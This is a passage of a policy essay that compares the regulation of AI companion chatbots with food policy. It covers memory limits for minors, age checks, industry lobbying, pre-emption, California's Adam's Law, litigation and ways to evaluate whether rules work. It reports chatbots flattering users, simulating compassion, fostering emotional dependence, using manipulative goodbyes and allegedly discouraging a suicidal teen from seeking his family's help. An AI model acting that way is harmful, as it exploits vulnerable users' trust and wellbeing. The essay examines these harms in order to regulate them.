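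The KIDS Act allows an assistant to use earlier conversations where safety requires it, but New York's memory restriction has no such exception. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it. New York's restriction may forbid the assistant from using the earlier conversation to warn her. S9051B does leave the state's earlier companion law in force, including its duty to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. That duty might justify remembering the 14-year-old's disclosure, but not the other child's allergy.

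Even a safety exception has a drawback, because the company must store what a user discloses in order to use it later. One solution is to keep two kinds of memory. The first would hold personal details that make conversations feel continuous, and would be off for minors. The second would hold only a short safety record, such as "possible suicide risk, Tuesday" or "peanut allergy". The assistant could consult this record when a question seemed dangerous, but could not use it to start a conversation or seem caring. The company would delete crisis records after a few weeks and could not use any safety record for advertising or training.

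This would still leave a company holding sensitive records about children. Some of the records would be wrong, since a joke or a line from a story could trigger a flag. Alerting parents helps many children but could endanger a child whose parents are the problem. These risks are good reasons to keep the record brief and have trained people review serious cases, but not to eliminate the record. New York's attorney general or legislature should add a clear safety exception before a child comes to harm.

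### Keeping minors out

Character.AI chose a simpler approach. In October 2025, after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. It limited them to two hours of chat a day until then, and afterward offered them other features, such as making stories and videos. The company said that minors were less than a tenth of its users, so it lost relatively little by closing chat to them. Teenagers could lie about their age or, like some of the Chinese users who lost their companions, move to another app.

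Any rule that treats minors differently requires a company to determine which users are minors. Age assurance can involve verifying age with proof such as an identity document, or estimating it from a person's face or behavior. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that the EU's KIDS Act would require AI assistants to use some form of age assurance, and that the European Commission has an app that can confirm that someone is old enough without revealing anything else. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification* (2026), a bill that came out of committee in May, would require chatbots to verify users' ages.

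New York requires providers to restrict an assistant for each user until they have used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. A user's own claim to be 18 isn't enough. Providers must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't use government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and must generally delete the age data immediately after the check.

Age estimation can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. Suppose an app has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its system passes 10 percent of the minors as adults and flags 5 percent of the adults as minors. It would give 10,000 minors the adult version and ask 45,000 adults to prove their age or accept the restricted version. A third of the people it flagged would be adults. A stricter system would let fewer minors through but flag more adults.

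Determined teenagers will also get around the checks. When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography and other harmful content in July 2025, one VPN company, whose service can make users appear to be in another country, said sign-ups rose by more than 1,400 percent. Many of those sign-ups probably came from adults who value their privacy, so the figure doesn't show how many children evaded the checks. Some people fooled facial checks with images of a video game character. But a check that stops most 11-year-olds is useful even if many 16-year-olds evade it, so ITIF goes too far in considering age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy. Still, a rule that helps only if age checks are perfect will fail.

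Australia relies heavily on such checks. Since March 2026, its online safety codes have required companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual content and from material promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Fraser and colleagues call measures like these "locks and blocks". They consider Australia's measures strong, as well as its requirements for companies to account for their actions, but think the chatbot code does too little about harmful relationships. A child can become very attached to a companion that never says anything explicit. OpenAI's voluntary policies do address unhealthy attachment, but they give outsiders few ways to check compliance.

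### Protecting adults too

Governments have good reasons to protect children first. Children are still learning how to handle disagreement and friendship, they are less able to recognize manipulation, and they can't meaningfully consent to a product designed to hold their attention. Legislators of all parties find it easier to agree on protecting children. Rules for minors also let a government test restrictions that would be harder to defend for adults, such as a ban on romantic AI companions.

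But the evidence of harm comes mostly from adults. The trials of sycophancy, relationship-seeking and manipulative goodbyes described earlier all recruited adults, and such trials are hard to run on children. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, found documented emotional harms in both groups but limited scientific evidence on minors. It recommends reducing extreme harms for all users. Fraser and colleagues add that vulnerability depends on circumstances as well as age. A recently widowed man of 60 may be more at risk from a flattering companion chatbot than a contented girl of 16, but age is much easier to write into law than circumstances. Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care toward all users, which would cover both people, though companies would find it harder to know in advance whether they had complied.

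Food policy suggests that rules covering everyone can protect children better than rules limited to children. Britain's 2007 rules on television food advertising covered only children's programs, and advertisers moved to programs that children watched with their parents. London introduced its ban on junk food advertising on public transport to reduce childhood obesity, but applied it regardless of who was likely to see the posters. A government could likewise require every assistant to let users leave without pressure, keep unprompted personal messages off by default and stop siding automatically with the user. These rules would protect adults as well as teenagers who lie about their age. Age checks would then matter only for features that some adults reasonably want and children should not have, such as romantic role-play.

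## Preparing for lobbying, pre-emption and lawsuits

Food companies have resisted regulation by funding favorable research, getting higher levels of government to overrule cities, bargaining with legislators and suing. AI companies have used some of these tactics but have not opposed every rule. OpenAI lobbied against one California bill on children's chatbots in 2025 and endorsed a longer one in 2026. Anyone drafting a rule should prepare for support as well as opposition, because a supportive company will also want changes.

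### Who pays for research and who holds the data

In 2014, Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million to help academics set up the Global Energy Balance Network, a group that played down diet as a cause of obesity and emphasized lack of exercise. The New York Times reported the funding in August 2015. Emails published later that year showed that a Coca-Cola executive had helped choose the group's leaders and edit its mission statement. The University of Colorado returned $1 million, and the network soon shut down.

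Research with industry funding or ties often reaches conclusions that suit the industry. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues (PLOS Medicine, 2013) examined systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. Five of the six conclusions from reviewers who declared ties to the food industry were that the evidence was too weak to establish a link, while ten of the twelve from reviewers who declared no ties were that there was a link. The sample is small, and companies may simply fund researchers who already agree with them, but either way a legislator who reads the results gets a skewed picture.

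Some research with ties to AI companies has reported unfavorable findings. Fang and colleagues worked with OpenAI and still reported that heavier users ended up lonelier, and a team at Meta published evidence that people's ratings can reward flattery. Access to data is a bigger problem. OpenAI's own study covered over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, while most outside researchers have to recruit volunteers or simulate users. A company that controls the data can limit which questions outside researchers can answer, so it has less need for a front group. AI companies could also drop studies with unfavorable results. Court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025 alleged that Meta did this after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta said the study's method was flawed.

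Companies also choose which statistics to publish. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2026) wrote that almost 90 percent of teenagers on ChatGPT use it in any given week to learn, look something up, build a skill or get work done. A girl who gets help with algebra on Monday and confides in ChatGPT every night would count toward that figure. OpenAI has also said teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. If 95 of every 100 spent 8 minutes and the other 5 spent two hours, the average would be 13.6 minutes. A regulator needs to know how many teenagers are heavy users, so a rule should require companies to report how use is distributed and to let independent researchers study the underlying data.

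California's new law on children's chatbots, Adam's Law, requires independent audits but keeps the reports confidential. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the attorney general can request an audit report for cause and, from 2028, will publish an annual report on the audits.

### Pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. By 2018, four cities in the San Francisco Bay Area had taxed sugary drinks. Beverage companies spent about $7 million to put a measure on California's ballot that would have required two thirds of voters to approve almost any local tax increase, including taxes for fire services and libraries. Legislators were alarmed enough to make a deal. They banned new local taxes on soda and other groceries until 2031 but left the four existing taxes in place, and the companies withdrew their measure.

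The deal later weakened. A state appeals court ruled in 2023 that California could not withhold sales tax revenue from self-governing cities as punishment for defying the ban, and voters in Santa Cruz approved a soda tax in November 2024. But by then, one deal in Sacramento had given the companies six years without a new local tax in the state and spared them a separate campaign in every city. The deal also left researchers with less evidence, because they learn a lot by comparing places that have a rule with places that don't.

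Opponents of state AI laws have tried the same approach in Washington, so far with less success. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Another attempt that November, described in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), also failed. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

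The Consumer Federation of America called the order "patently unlawful". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. States have kept legislating, and New York enacted its list of restricted chatbot features ten months after the order. The order also called for a proposal to Congress that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. Rules limited to minors are therefore politically safer than rules for everyone, although most of the evidence of harm comes from adults.

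Congress could still override the states. A House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It covers state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so a lot would depend on how courts read "development." A ban on training models to maximize return visits clearly concerns development, so it is more likely to be pre-empted than a ban on making users feel guilty for leaving, which concerns the finished product. This is another reason to regulate behavior instead of training.

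*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later draft by Senate negotiators that offers more in exchange for overriding state AI laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress made a similar trade in food policy in 2010, when it required large restaurant chains to post calorie counts and barred states and cities from setting different requirements for them. The restaurant industry supported this because it wanted one national standard. The chains didn't have to comply until May 2018.

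States should ask that federal law set a minimum they can exceed, even though a uniform rule has advantages, since a provider can't easily run fifty versions of an assistant. If federal law overrides state laws instead, those laws should stay in force until the day companies have to comply with the federal one.

### How California got Adam's Law

California's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviors. One was excessive sycophancy, which the bill defined as putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a coalition led by a technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that any general-purpose model could foreseeably behave in these ways, so companies would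 have to exclude everyone under 18. The coalition also argued that some answers should take account of a child's beliefs, as when a seven-year-old asks about Santa.

Governor Gavin Newsom largely agreed. He vetoed the bill in October 2025 because it might unintentionally create a total ban, and promised to work on a replacement the next year. The bill's author, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, was furious. Her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) points out that OpenAI announced mature content for verified adults less than 24 hours after the veto. Still, the industry's objection had merit, because every existing model can occasionally flatter a teenager.

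Common Sense Media, the child advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure with new restrictions on the AI systems children could use. OpenAI proposed a rival measure that, according to CalMatters (2026), largely reflected existing law. Under the terms of both measures, the one with more votes would prevail, so OpenAI's milder measure could have defeated the stricter one. In January 2026, the two organizations instead agreed on a single measure. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it would require age checks, ban advertising targeted at children, and prevent manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

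LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that some other advocates thought the agreement would shield technology companies from accountability. By February 12, OpenAI had dropped the measure before it reached voters. This relieved Encode AI and Fairplay (2026), two advocacy groups that had been ready to campaign against it.

The debate then moved back to the legislature, where SB 1119 became Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations. The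 resulting bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. OpenAI urged Newsom to sign it, and he did so on September 10.

Most of the law's requirements take effect in July 2027. For minors, companies must turn off notifications and most memory of earlier conversations by default, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging emotional reliance, discouraging breaks, claiming to have feelings, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context".

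Requiring "reasonable measures" fixes the main flaw in AB 1064, because a company can comply without guaranteeing that its model will never fail. But the new wording on flattery is weaker. AB 1064 covered an assistant that tells a child what she wants to hear at the expense of the truth. Adam's Law covers excessive praise, so an assistant that calmly agrees that a quarrel was all her sister's fault may comply. However, the ban on discouraging breaks covers manipulative goodbyes, which AB 1064 didn't mention.

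Companies got other changes too. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that, three days before the final vote, legislators narrowed the situations in which families can sue. OpenAI's chief executive had sought to speak to the governor that week, but it is unclear whether he influenced the amendment. Companies that exclude minors are exempt from part of the law, but *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that they must still check users' ages and publish a description of how they do so. Forlini therefore overstates the exemption in reporting that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18.

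OpenAI's support for the law is useful even if it is partly self-interested. The company had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with many of the same protections, ten days before it sent its letter, so the law will cost it less than it will cost rivals that haven't started. According to a California Assembly analysis of a parallel bill, one group complained of disproportionate costs for startups, and a children's advocacy group complained that the bill was too weak. OpenAI also changed its position quickly. In 2025, its policy chief supported a federal approach in place of state laws, and its president gave tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed state AI laws. A legislator should welcome a company's help in finding wording that works, but ask independent experts to check what each amendment removes.

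### Challenging the rules in court

Food companies in Latin America have often sued over labeling rules and usually lost. PepsiCo and Kellogg challenged Chile's ban on cartoon characters on packages that carry warning labels, arguing that it violated their trademark rights, but the ban stayed in force. In Mexico, an industry group persuaded a judge to block publication of new warning label rules in early 2020, but a higher court reversed the order within days. The labels took effect that October. Companies kept suing until the Supreme Court upheld the labels in May 2024.

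Companies can also challenge how a regulator measures their products. Kellogg's argued in 2022 that England should score breakfast cereals together with the milk people add, which would have moved some of them below the limit for restricted products. The High Court disagreed. An AI company might likewise argue that a regulator's test conversations don't resemble real use, so the regulator should publish evidence that they do before enforcing a limit.

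The U.S. Constitution's free speech protections make American rules easier to challenge. San Francisco passed a rule in 2015 requiring billboards for sugary drinks to carry a health warning covering at least 20 percent of the ad. A federal appeals court blocked it in 2019. Governments can require companies to state plain, uncontroversial facts, but not if the requirement is unjustified or too burdensome. The city's own evidence suggested that a warning half the size could work, so the court found the larger one too burdensome.

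By that standard, a short notice that an assistant is an AI is probably safe. A notice that an AI companion doesn't feel love would be easier to challenge, because some philosophers and companies think it's an open question whether machines have feelings.

Limits on an assistant's answers are even riskier. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because the games were protected speech. A provider could make the same argument against a law that bans flattery. Design rules have done somewhat better in court. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of California's law on addictive social media feeds in place, partly on procedural grounds, but blocked a provision on displaying the number of likes. Rules on default settings for notifications and memory are closer to rules on feed design than to limits on answers.

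Risk assessment requirements may also face legal challenges. In 2024, the same appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services report on whether their designs could expose children to harmful content, because it forced companies to give opinions on controversial speech. The assessments in Adam's Law cover physical, psychological and privacy harms instead, so they should be easier to defend.

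Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at an early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech, and let most of a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide proceed. In January 2026, before a final ruling on the merits, the parties agreed in principle to settle (Figueroa, 2026, *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*). Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's preliminary view. Legislators should therefore write each restriction as a separate clause that can survive if a court strikes down another.

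### Why early obesity suits failed

Lawsuits are also a policy tool because they can force a company to pay for harm, change its product and disclose internal documents. In 2002, two New York teenagers and their parents sued McDonald's, claiming its food had made the girls obese and ill. A judge dismissed the case in 2003. He reasoned that people already know too much fast food is unhealthy, and that the girls hadn't shown how much of their weight came from McDonald's rather than other food, lack of exercise or family history.

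An appeals court revived the deceptive advertising claims in 2005. But in 2010, the trial court refused to let the teenagers sue on behalf of a larger group, because each member would have had to prove separately what caused their illness. The individual claims were too small to be worth pursuing, and the case ended soon afterward.

Meanwhile, about half the states protected the industry with laws, often called "cheeseburger bills", that barred suits blaming food companies for customers' obesity. Many of these laws still allowed suits against companies that knowingly broke labeling or marketing rules. The U.S. House of Representatives passed a national version in 2004 and 2005, but the Senate didn't. States passed these laws before any food company had lost a major obesity case. AI legislation could similarly protect companies from suits long before courts have worked out what those companies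 owe their users.

San Francisco's December 2025 lawsuit avoids some of these problems. The city sued ten manufacturers, including Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola and Nestlé, under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It alleges that they designed and marketed ultra-processed food to encourage overeating while knowing about the harm. Because the city is suing over the companies' conduct toward the public, it doesn't have to prove that a particular product caused a particular person's diabetes.

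Individuals still face that obstacle. Bryce Martinez of Pennsylvania sued many of the same companies in 2024 after developing type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease as a teenager. A federal judge dismissed his suit in August 2025 because he hadn't specified which products he ate, when, or how much.

### Suing over chatbots

Chatbot plaintiffs often have the record that Martinez lacked, a chat log of what the user wrote, what the assistant answered and when. Adam Raine's parents allege, citing his logs, that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI, which can quote the same conversations, denies responsibility. It has argued that he misused the product, that he had struggled with suicidal thoughts for years, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

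State governments have now joined families in suing OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida sued in June and British Columbia in September, and that private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for teenagers and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

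The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. That demand has little to do with flattering teenagers, and a consumer protection court is poorly placed to judge it.

Suits like these can lead to large settlements. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta agreed in August to settle with nearly every state for $18 billion and to strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. But the settlement didn't bind Meta's competitors. The coalition suing OpenAI is also smaller and more partisan than the one that sued Meta in 2023. It has eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, whereas 42 sued Meta.

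### Proving design and causation

Legal scholars disagree about which body of law should govern AI companions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* summarizes several proposals, including Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero's argument that judges should apply product liability to AI software. That would let users sue over a defective design or a missing warning. The table compares the main things a plaintiff must prove in the two fields, though details vary by state.

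| What the plaintiff must show | Ultra-processed food | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design: the product was more dangerous than people would expect, or a safer design was practical | The food encourages overeating in a way buyers don't expect, or a different recipe would have avoided it | The assistant reinforced a delusion or discouraged the user from seeking help, and a practical change would have prevented it |
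| Missing warning: the company should have warned of a danger, and a warning would have changed what happened | Hard, because most people know junk food is unhealthy | Easier for hidden flattery, but a dependent user might have ignored the warning |
| Causation: the product contributed substantially to this person's injury | Years of meals from many companies, plus genes and exercise | Detailed logs, but also earlier illness, family trouble and other influences |
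| Deception, in state suits: the company's claims or omissions were likely to mislead consumers | Health claims and marketing, compared with internal research | Safety claims, compared with internal tests and release decisions |

Evidence that an assistant could have been designed more safely is unusually easy to find. A plaintiff can point to an earlier version of the same model, a competitor's answer to the same prompt, or better instructions that reduce sycophancy without making the assistant cold. OpenAI's return to an earlier model in April 2025 showed that a less flattering version was available, and switching models is much easier than changing a cookie recipe.

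Causation is harder, even with good trials. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 25 percent of people with relationship-seeking models came to want the AI more while liking it less, compared with 21 percent of those with relationship-avoiding ones. If a court treated this pattern as an injury, the chance that relationship-seeking caused it in a given person would be roughly

$$\frac{p_{\text{exposed}} - p_{\text{unexposed}}}{p_{\text{exposed}}} = \frac{25 - 21}{25} = 16\%$$

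For people who also had emotional conversations, the figures were about 27 and 18 percent, which gives 33 percent. A civil plaintiff generally has to show that causation is more than 50 percent likely, so these statistics would be enough by themselves only if the product at least doubled the risk. The calculation also assumes that relationship-seeking didn't worsen cases that would have happened anyway. A plaintiff will therefore need evidence about her own case, such as messages in which the assistant talked her out of seeing a friend.

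A regulator doesn't face the same hurdle. An effect on 4 people in 100 is too weak to win most individual cases, but it could reach millions of users and justify changing the product. States suing for deception also generally don't have to prove that each user was harmed, at least when they seek penalties instead of damages. They do need evidence of what the company knew and what it told the public. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent could matter in such a case if internal records contradicted it. The risk is that lawyers will advise companies to promise less.

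Legislators should also decide how a new rule affects these suits. A company that passes a regulator's sycophancy test will want the pass to protect it from liability. A court could reasonably treat the pass as evidence that the company was careful, but full immunity would be a mistake because the test covers only known problems and the company may have private evidence of others. OpenAI had such evidence when its own testers said that the April 2025 update felt off.

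## Testing whether a rule worked

Researchers test whether a food policy worked by checking a series of effects. Companies have to comply, and their products or prices have to change. Shoppers then have to buy something different, and their overall diet has to improve before their health can. There is less evidence for the later effects, partly because health changes slowly and has many other causes.

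In Chile, more than 97 percent of the products that needed a warning label carried one, manufacturers changed their recipes, and households bought less sugar. The effect on children's weight is still unclear. *Institutional gatekeeping of food and beverage marketing in schools and youth sport* (Xing and Wu, 2026) describes two studies based on the same national monitoring of schoolchildren. One found no sustained fall in overweight or obesity by 2019. The other used records of 321,597 children aged 4 to 6 and estimated that 18 months under the law made them less likely to be overweight, but the researchers couldn't check whether the groups they compared had shown similar trends in overweight beforehand. According to *Changes in Children's Adherence to Sustainable Healthy Diets*, childhood obesity in Chile fell from 24.6 percent in 2016 to 23.3 percent in 2023, a drop small enough to have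 many possible causes.

Most evaluations of food regulations don't measure effects on health. *Effectiveness of sugar taxation policies in Asia and Africa* (Fernandes, Jodalli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven studies from India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Thailand. Consumption of taxed drinks fell by 2.5 to 19 percent, but none of the studies reported health outcomes. *Would Reducing Children's Exposure to Food Advertising Prevent Unhealthy Weight Gain?* describes a global review of the evidence on marketing limits that found no studies measuring body weight.

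### Drink taxes and children's weight

England weighs and measures about a million schoolchildren a year, at ages 4 to 5 and 10 to 11. Rogers, Cummins and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children*, used these records to compare obesity in November 2019, 19 months after the Soft Drinks Industry Levy began, with the level expected from the trend before the levy was announced. Among girls aged 10 to 11, obesity was 1.6 percentage points lower than expected (margin of error 1.1 to 2.1), a relative reduction of 8 percent. They found no overall change among boys of that age or children aged 4 to 5.

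Obesity among these girls rose from an average of 17.3 percent before the announcement to 17.9 percent afterward, so the estimated benefit depends on how fast it would otherwise have risen. The same method put obesity among older boys at schools in the least deprived areas 1.6 points higher than expected. The levy can hardly have made those boys heavier, so something else was probably affecting the trends, and it may have affected the girls' result too. Because the levy covered the whole country, the researchers had no untaxed region for comparison.

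American cities with drink taxes have untaxed neighbors to compare them with. In *The Philadelphia Beverage Tax and Pediatric Weight Outcomes*, Gregory, Roberto and colleagues followed 136,078 young people in and around Philadelphia. Two years after the tax began, they found no effect on obesity or on average body mass index (weight relative to height). The estimated odds of obesity were 1.02 times what they would have been without the tax, with a range from 0.97 to 1.08, so a large benefit is very unlikely. Yet chain-store sales of taxed drinks had fallen by more than a third, even after counting purchases outside the city. Roberto told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that a health effect was "a really tall order" for such a policy.

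Other cities had slightly better results. *Sweetened Beverage Tax Implementation and Change in Body Mass Index Among Children* (Jones-Smith, Knox and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,794 children in Seattle with 4,519 nearby. BMI, measured as a percentage of the obesity threshold for each child's age and sex, fell by 0.9 points more in Seattle (range 0.6 to 1.2). For a typical child in the study, that is roughly 0.3 kilograms. The main analysis included only children with a recorded weight every year for five years, who may not be typical.

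*City-Level Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes and Youth Body Mass Index Percentile* (Young, Hedderson and colleagues, 2024) compared four taxed Californian cities with 40 similar untaxed ones. Children's average BMI percentile fell by 1.6 points relative to the untaxed cities, but the share with obesity didn't change significantly. *City-Level Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes and Changes in Adult Body Mass Index* (Liu, Young and colleagues, 2025) found no significant overall change in BMI among more than a million adults in the same cities.

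The Global Food Research Program's *Real world evidence of health impacts* (2025) lists a study from Mexico in which a 10 percent rise in drink prices was associated with a 3 percent relative fall in overweight and obesity among teenage girls. A study in Mauritius found no effect. Drink taxes may slow weight gain slightly in some children, but neither study found a large fall in childhood obesity.

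### Why lower sales may not improve health

The reduction in calories is usually too small to change weight much. Kevin Hall, who led the ultra-processed food trial, and other researchers estimated in the Lancet in 2011 that an adult who eats 24 fewer calories a day will eventually weigh about 1 kilogram less, with half of that change in the first year. At the higher estimate for the British levy, 18 fewer calories a day, an adult would eventually weigh about 0.75 kilograms less. At the lower estimate, about 2 fewer calories a day, the difference would be less than 0.1 kilograms.

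People may also replace the calories they cut. Di Novi and Salari cite an American study in which higher soda taxes reduced how much soda children drank but not their total calories, because they switched to other high-calorie drinks. Sales data can also miss part of the market. PLOS's *Analysis of nearly 7 billion Taco Bell transactions* reports that drink taxes had no effect on the drink calories people bought at that chain. A study of supermarkets would not show this.

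Teeth may show an effect sooner than weight, because less sugar in drinks can help teeth even if a child makes up the calories elsewhere. *Estimated impact of the UK soft drinks industry levy* (Rogers, Conway and colleagues, 2023) studied hospital admissions in England for removing children's decayed teeth. Admissions were 12.1 percent lower than expected (range 7.2 to 17.0 percent), according to a summary in *What is the impact of the UK soft drinks industry levy* (Watt, 2024).

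But *The UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy and childhood hospital admissions for asthma* used the same method and found an even larger fall, 20.9 percent, in admissions for asthma. Sugary drinks may worsen asthma, but it would be surprising if the levy helped lungs more than teeth. Perhaps hospitals or doctors changed how they treated asthma during those years. An unexpectedly large effect on a loosely related outcome is a reason to check the method before concluding that the rule worked.

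### What made some food policies easier to evaluate

The most convincing food studies used data that the regulated companies did not control. Market research firms had recorded household purchases for years, English schools had weighed children since 2006, and one Californian health system had records on millions of patients. These sources also provided a baseline. Chile's evaluators had three years of purchase data from before the law, which nobody could have reconstructed accurately afterward.

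A comparison region is just as useful. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, which began in 2018. Researchers compared alcohol deaths and hospital admissions there with those in England, which had no such policy.

Staged rules also help, because a change at each stage is less likely to be a coincidence than a single change. Chile tightened its limits in steps, and Berkeley taxed drinks two years before the other three Californian cities. Young and colleagues also ran their analysis as if the taxes had started a year earlier, to check that no effect appeared before there was a tax.

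### The same chain for assistants

The table adapts the chain to a rule on sycophancy or emotional dependence.

| Food | Assistant | What to measure | Who can supply the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies comply | Providers comply | Whether required settings are on and users can leave without pressure | Anyone with an account |
| Products change | Behavior changes | Failure rates in long test conversations | Independent testers |
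| Purchases change | Use changes | Time, return visits and emotional conversations across all apps | Providers, phone makers, volunteers |
| Total diet improves | Reliance on other people recovers | Whom users turn to with a problem, and time spent with others | Users, through surveys |
| Health improves | Wellbeing improves | Loneliness, depression and anxiety | Users and health services |

A rule may achieve nothing, even with full compliance, if it targets the wrong feature. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave half of their participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. Participants noticed the memory, but it mostly made no difference to how they responded to the model and had no detectable effect on their wellbeing after a month. A longer trial with a commercial assistant might find larger effects. Still, a regulator that requires providers to turn memory off by default shouldn't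 treat the number of accounts with memory off as evidence that the rule worked.

The closest equivalent of a household purchase panel would be several thousand volunteers who let researchers record how long they use every app on their phones. They could also answer a short survey every few months. Kirk and colleagues gave their wellbeing questionnaires before and after the trial. A regulator could use the same questionnaires to make its results comparable with the trial's.

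### Who holds the data

Providers hold the most useful records, including conversations, time spent and the results of their own experiments. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A detailed application procedure took effect in October 2025. The research must concern risks such as serious harm to people's mental wellbeing, and a company can ask for changes to a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

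Legislators wrote that law mainly for social media, online shops and search engines, so it fits assistants poorly. If ChatGPT counted as a search engine because it searches the web, researchers might get data on its searches but not on a long conversation about a breakup. A small companion app would fall below the threshold. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and test those models, but it gives outside researchers no similar right.

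The United States has no general federal law that gives researchers access to companies' data. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a 2021 Senate bill, would have done so for social media but did not pass. American researchers therefore depend on companies' cooperation, court records or users themselves. Privacy laws in the EU and California let people request a copy of their own data, which they can give to researchers. These volunteers are probably not typical users, since people ashamed of how much they confide in a chatbot are unlikely to share their chats.

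A rule on assistants could require only modest access to data. Most evaluations would need only daily totals for each user, without names, linked to surveys of people who agree to take part. Researchers who need the conversations themselves could read them in a secure facility.

### Using a staggered rollout as an experiment

A law normally applies to everyone on the same day, which leaves no group to compare them with. A legislature could instead require the largest providers to introduce a change in steps. A randomly chosen third of adult users would get the new version in January, another third in April and the rest in July. At the end of March, researchers would compare the first group with the two groups still waiting. Providers already run similar tests to choose between releases.

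Craig and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes negotiate randomization with policymakers or providers if they do so at the planning stage. An independent body should assign the groups and run the surveys. The provider would have to give any other update to all the groups at once, or nobody could tell which change caused the result. Some rules, such as requiring an assistant to respond properly to suicidal thoughts, are too urgent to delay for any group.

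State laws may create a less tidy experiment. New York's restrictions for minors begin on January 1, 2027, and most of California's begin that July. Researchers could compare teenagers in the two states between those dates, but only if they survey both groups before New York's law takes effect. The comparison would also fail if providers applied New York's rules nationwide to avoid maintaining two versions.

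### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a rule removed the whole effect behind Kirk and colleagues' number needed to harm of 23, which is about 4.3 percentage points. The share of users who come to want the assistant more while liking it less would then fall from 25 percent to 20.7 percent. A trial would give one group the old version and another the new one. If the two shares are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed in each group is

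$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With the numbers filled in,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1875 + 0.1642)}{0.043^2} = \frac{2.757}{0.00185} \approx 1{,}490$$

The trial therefore needs about 1,500 people in each group. About a tenth of Kirk's participants dropped out between signing up and the end, so researchers should recruit around 1,660 per group. Rounding the lower share from 20.7 to 21 percent would raise the initial figure of 1,500 to about 1,730.

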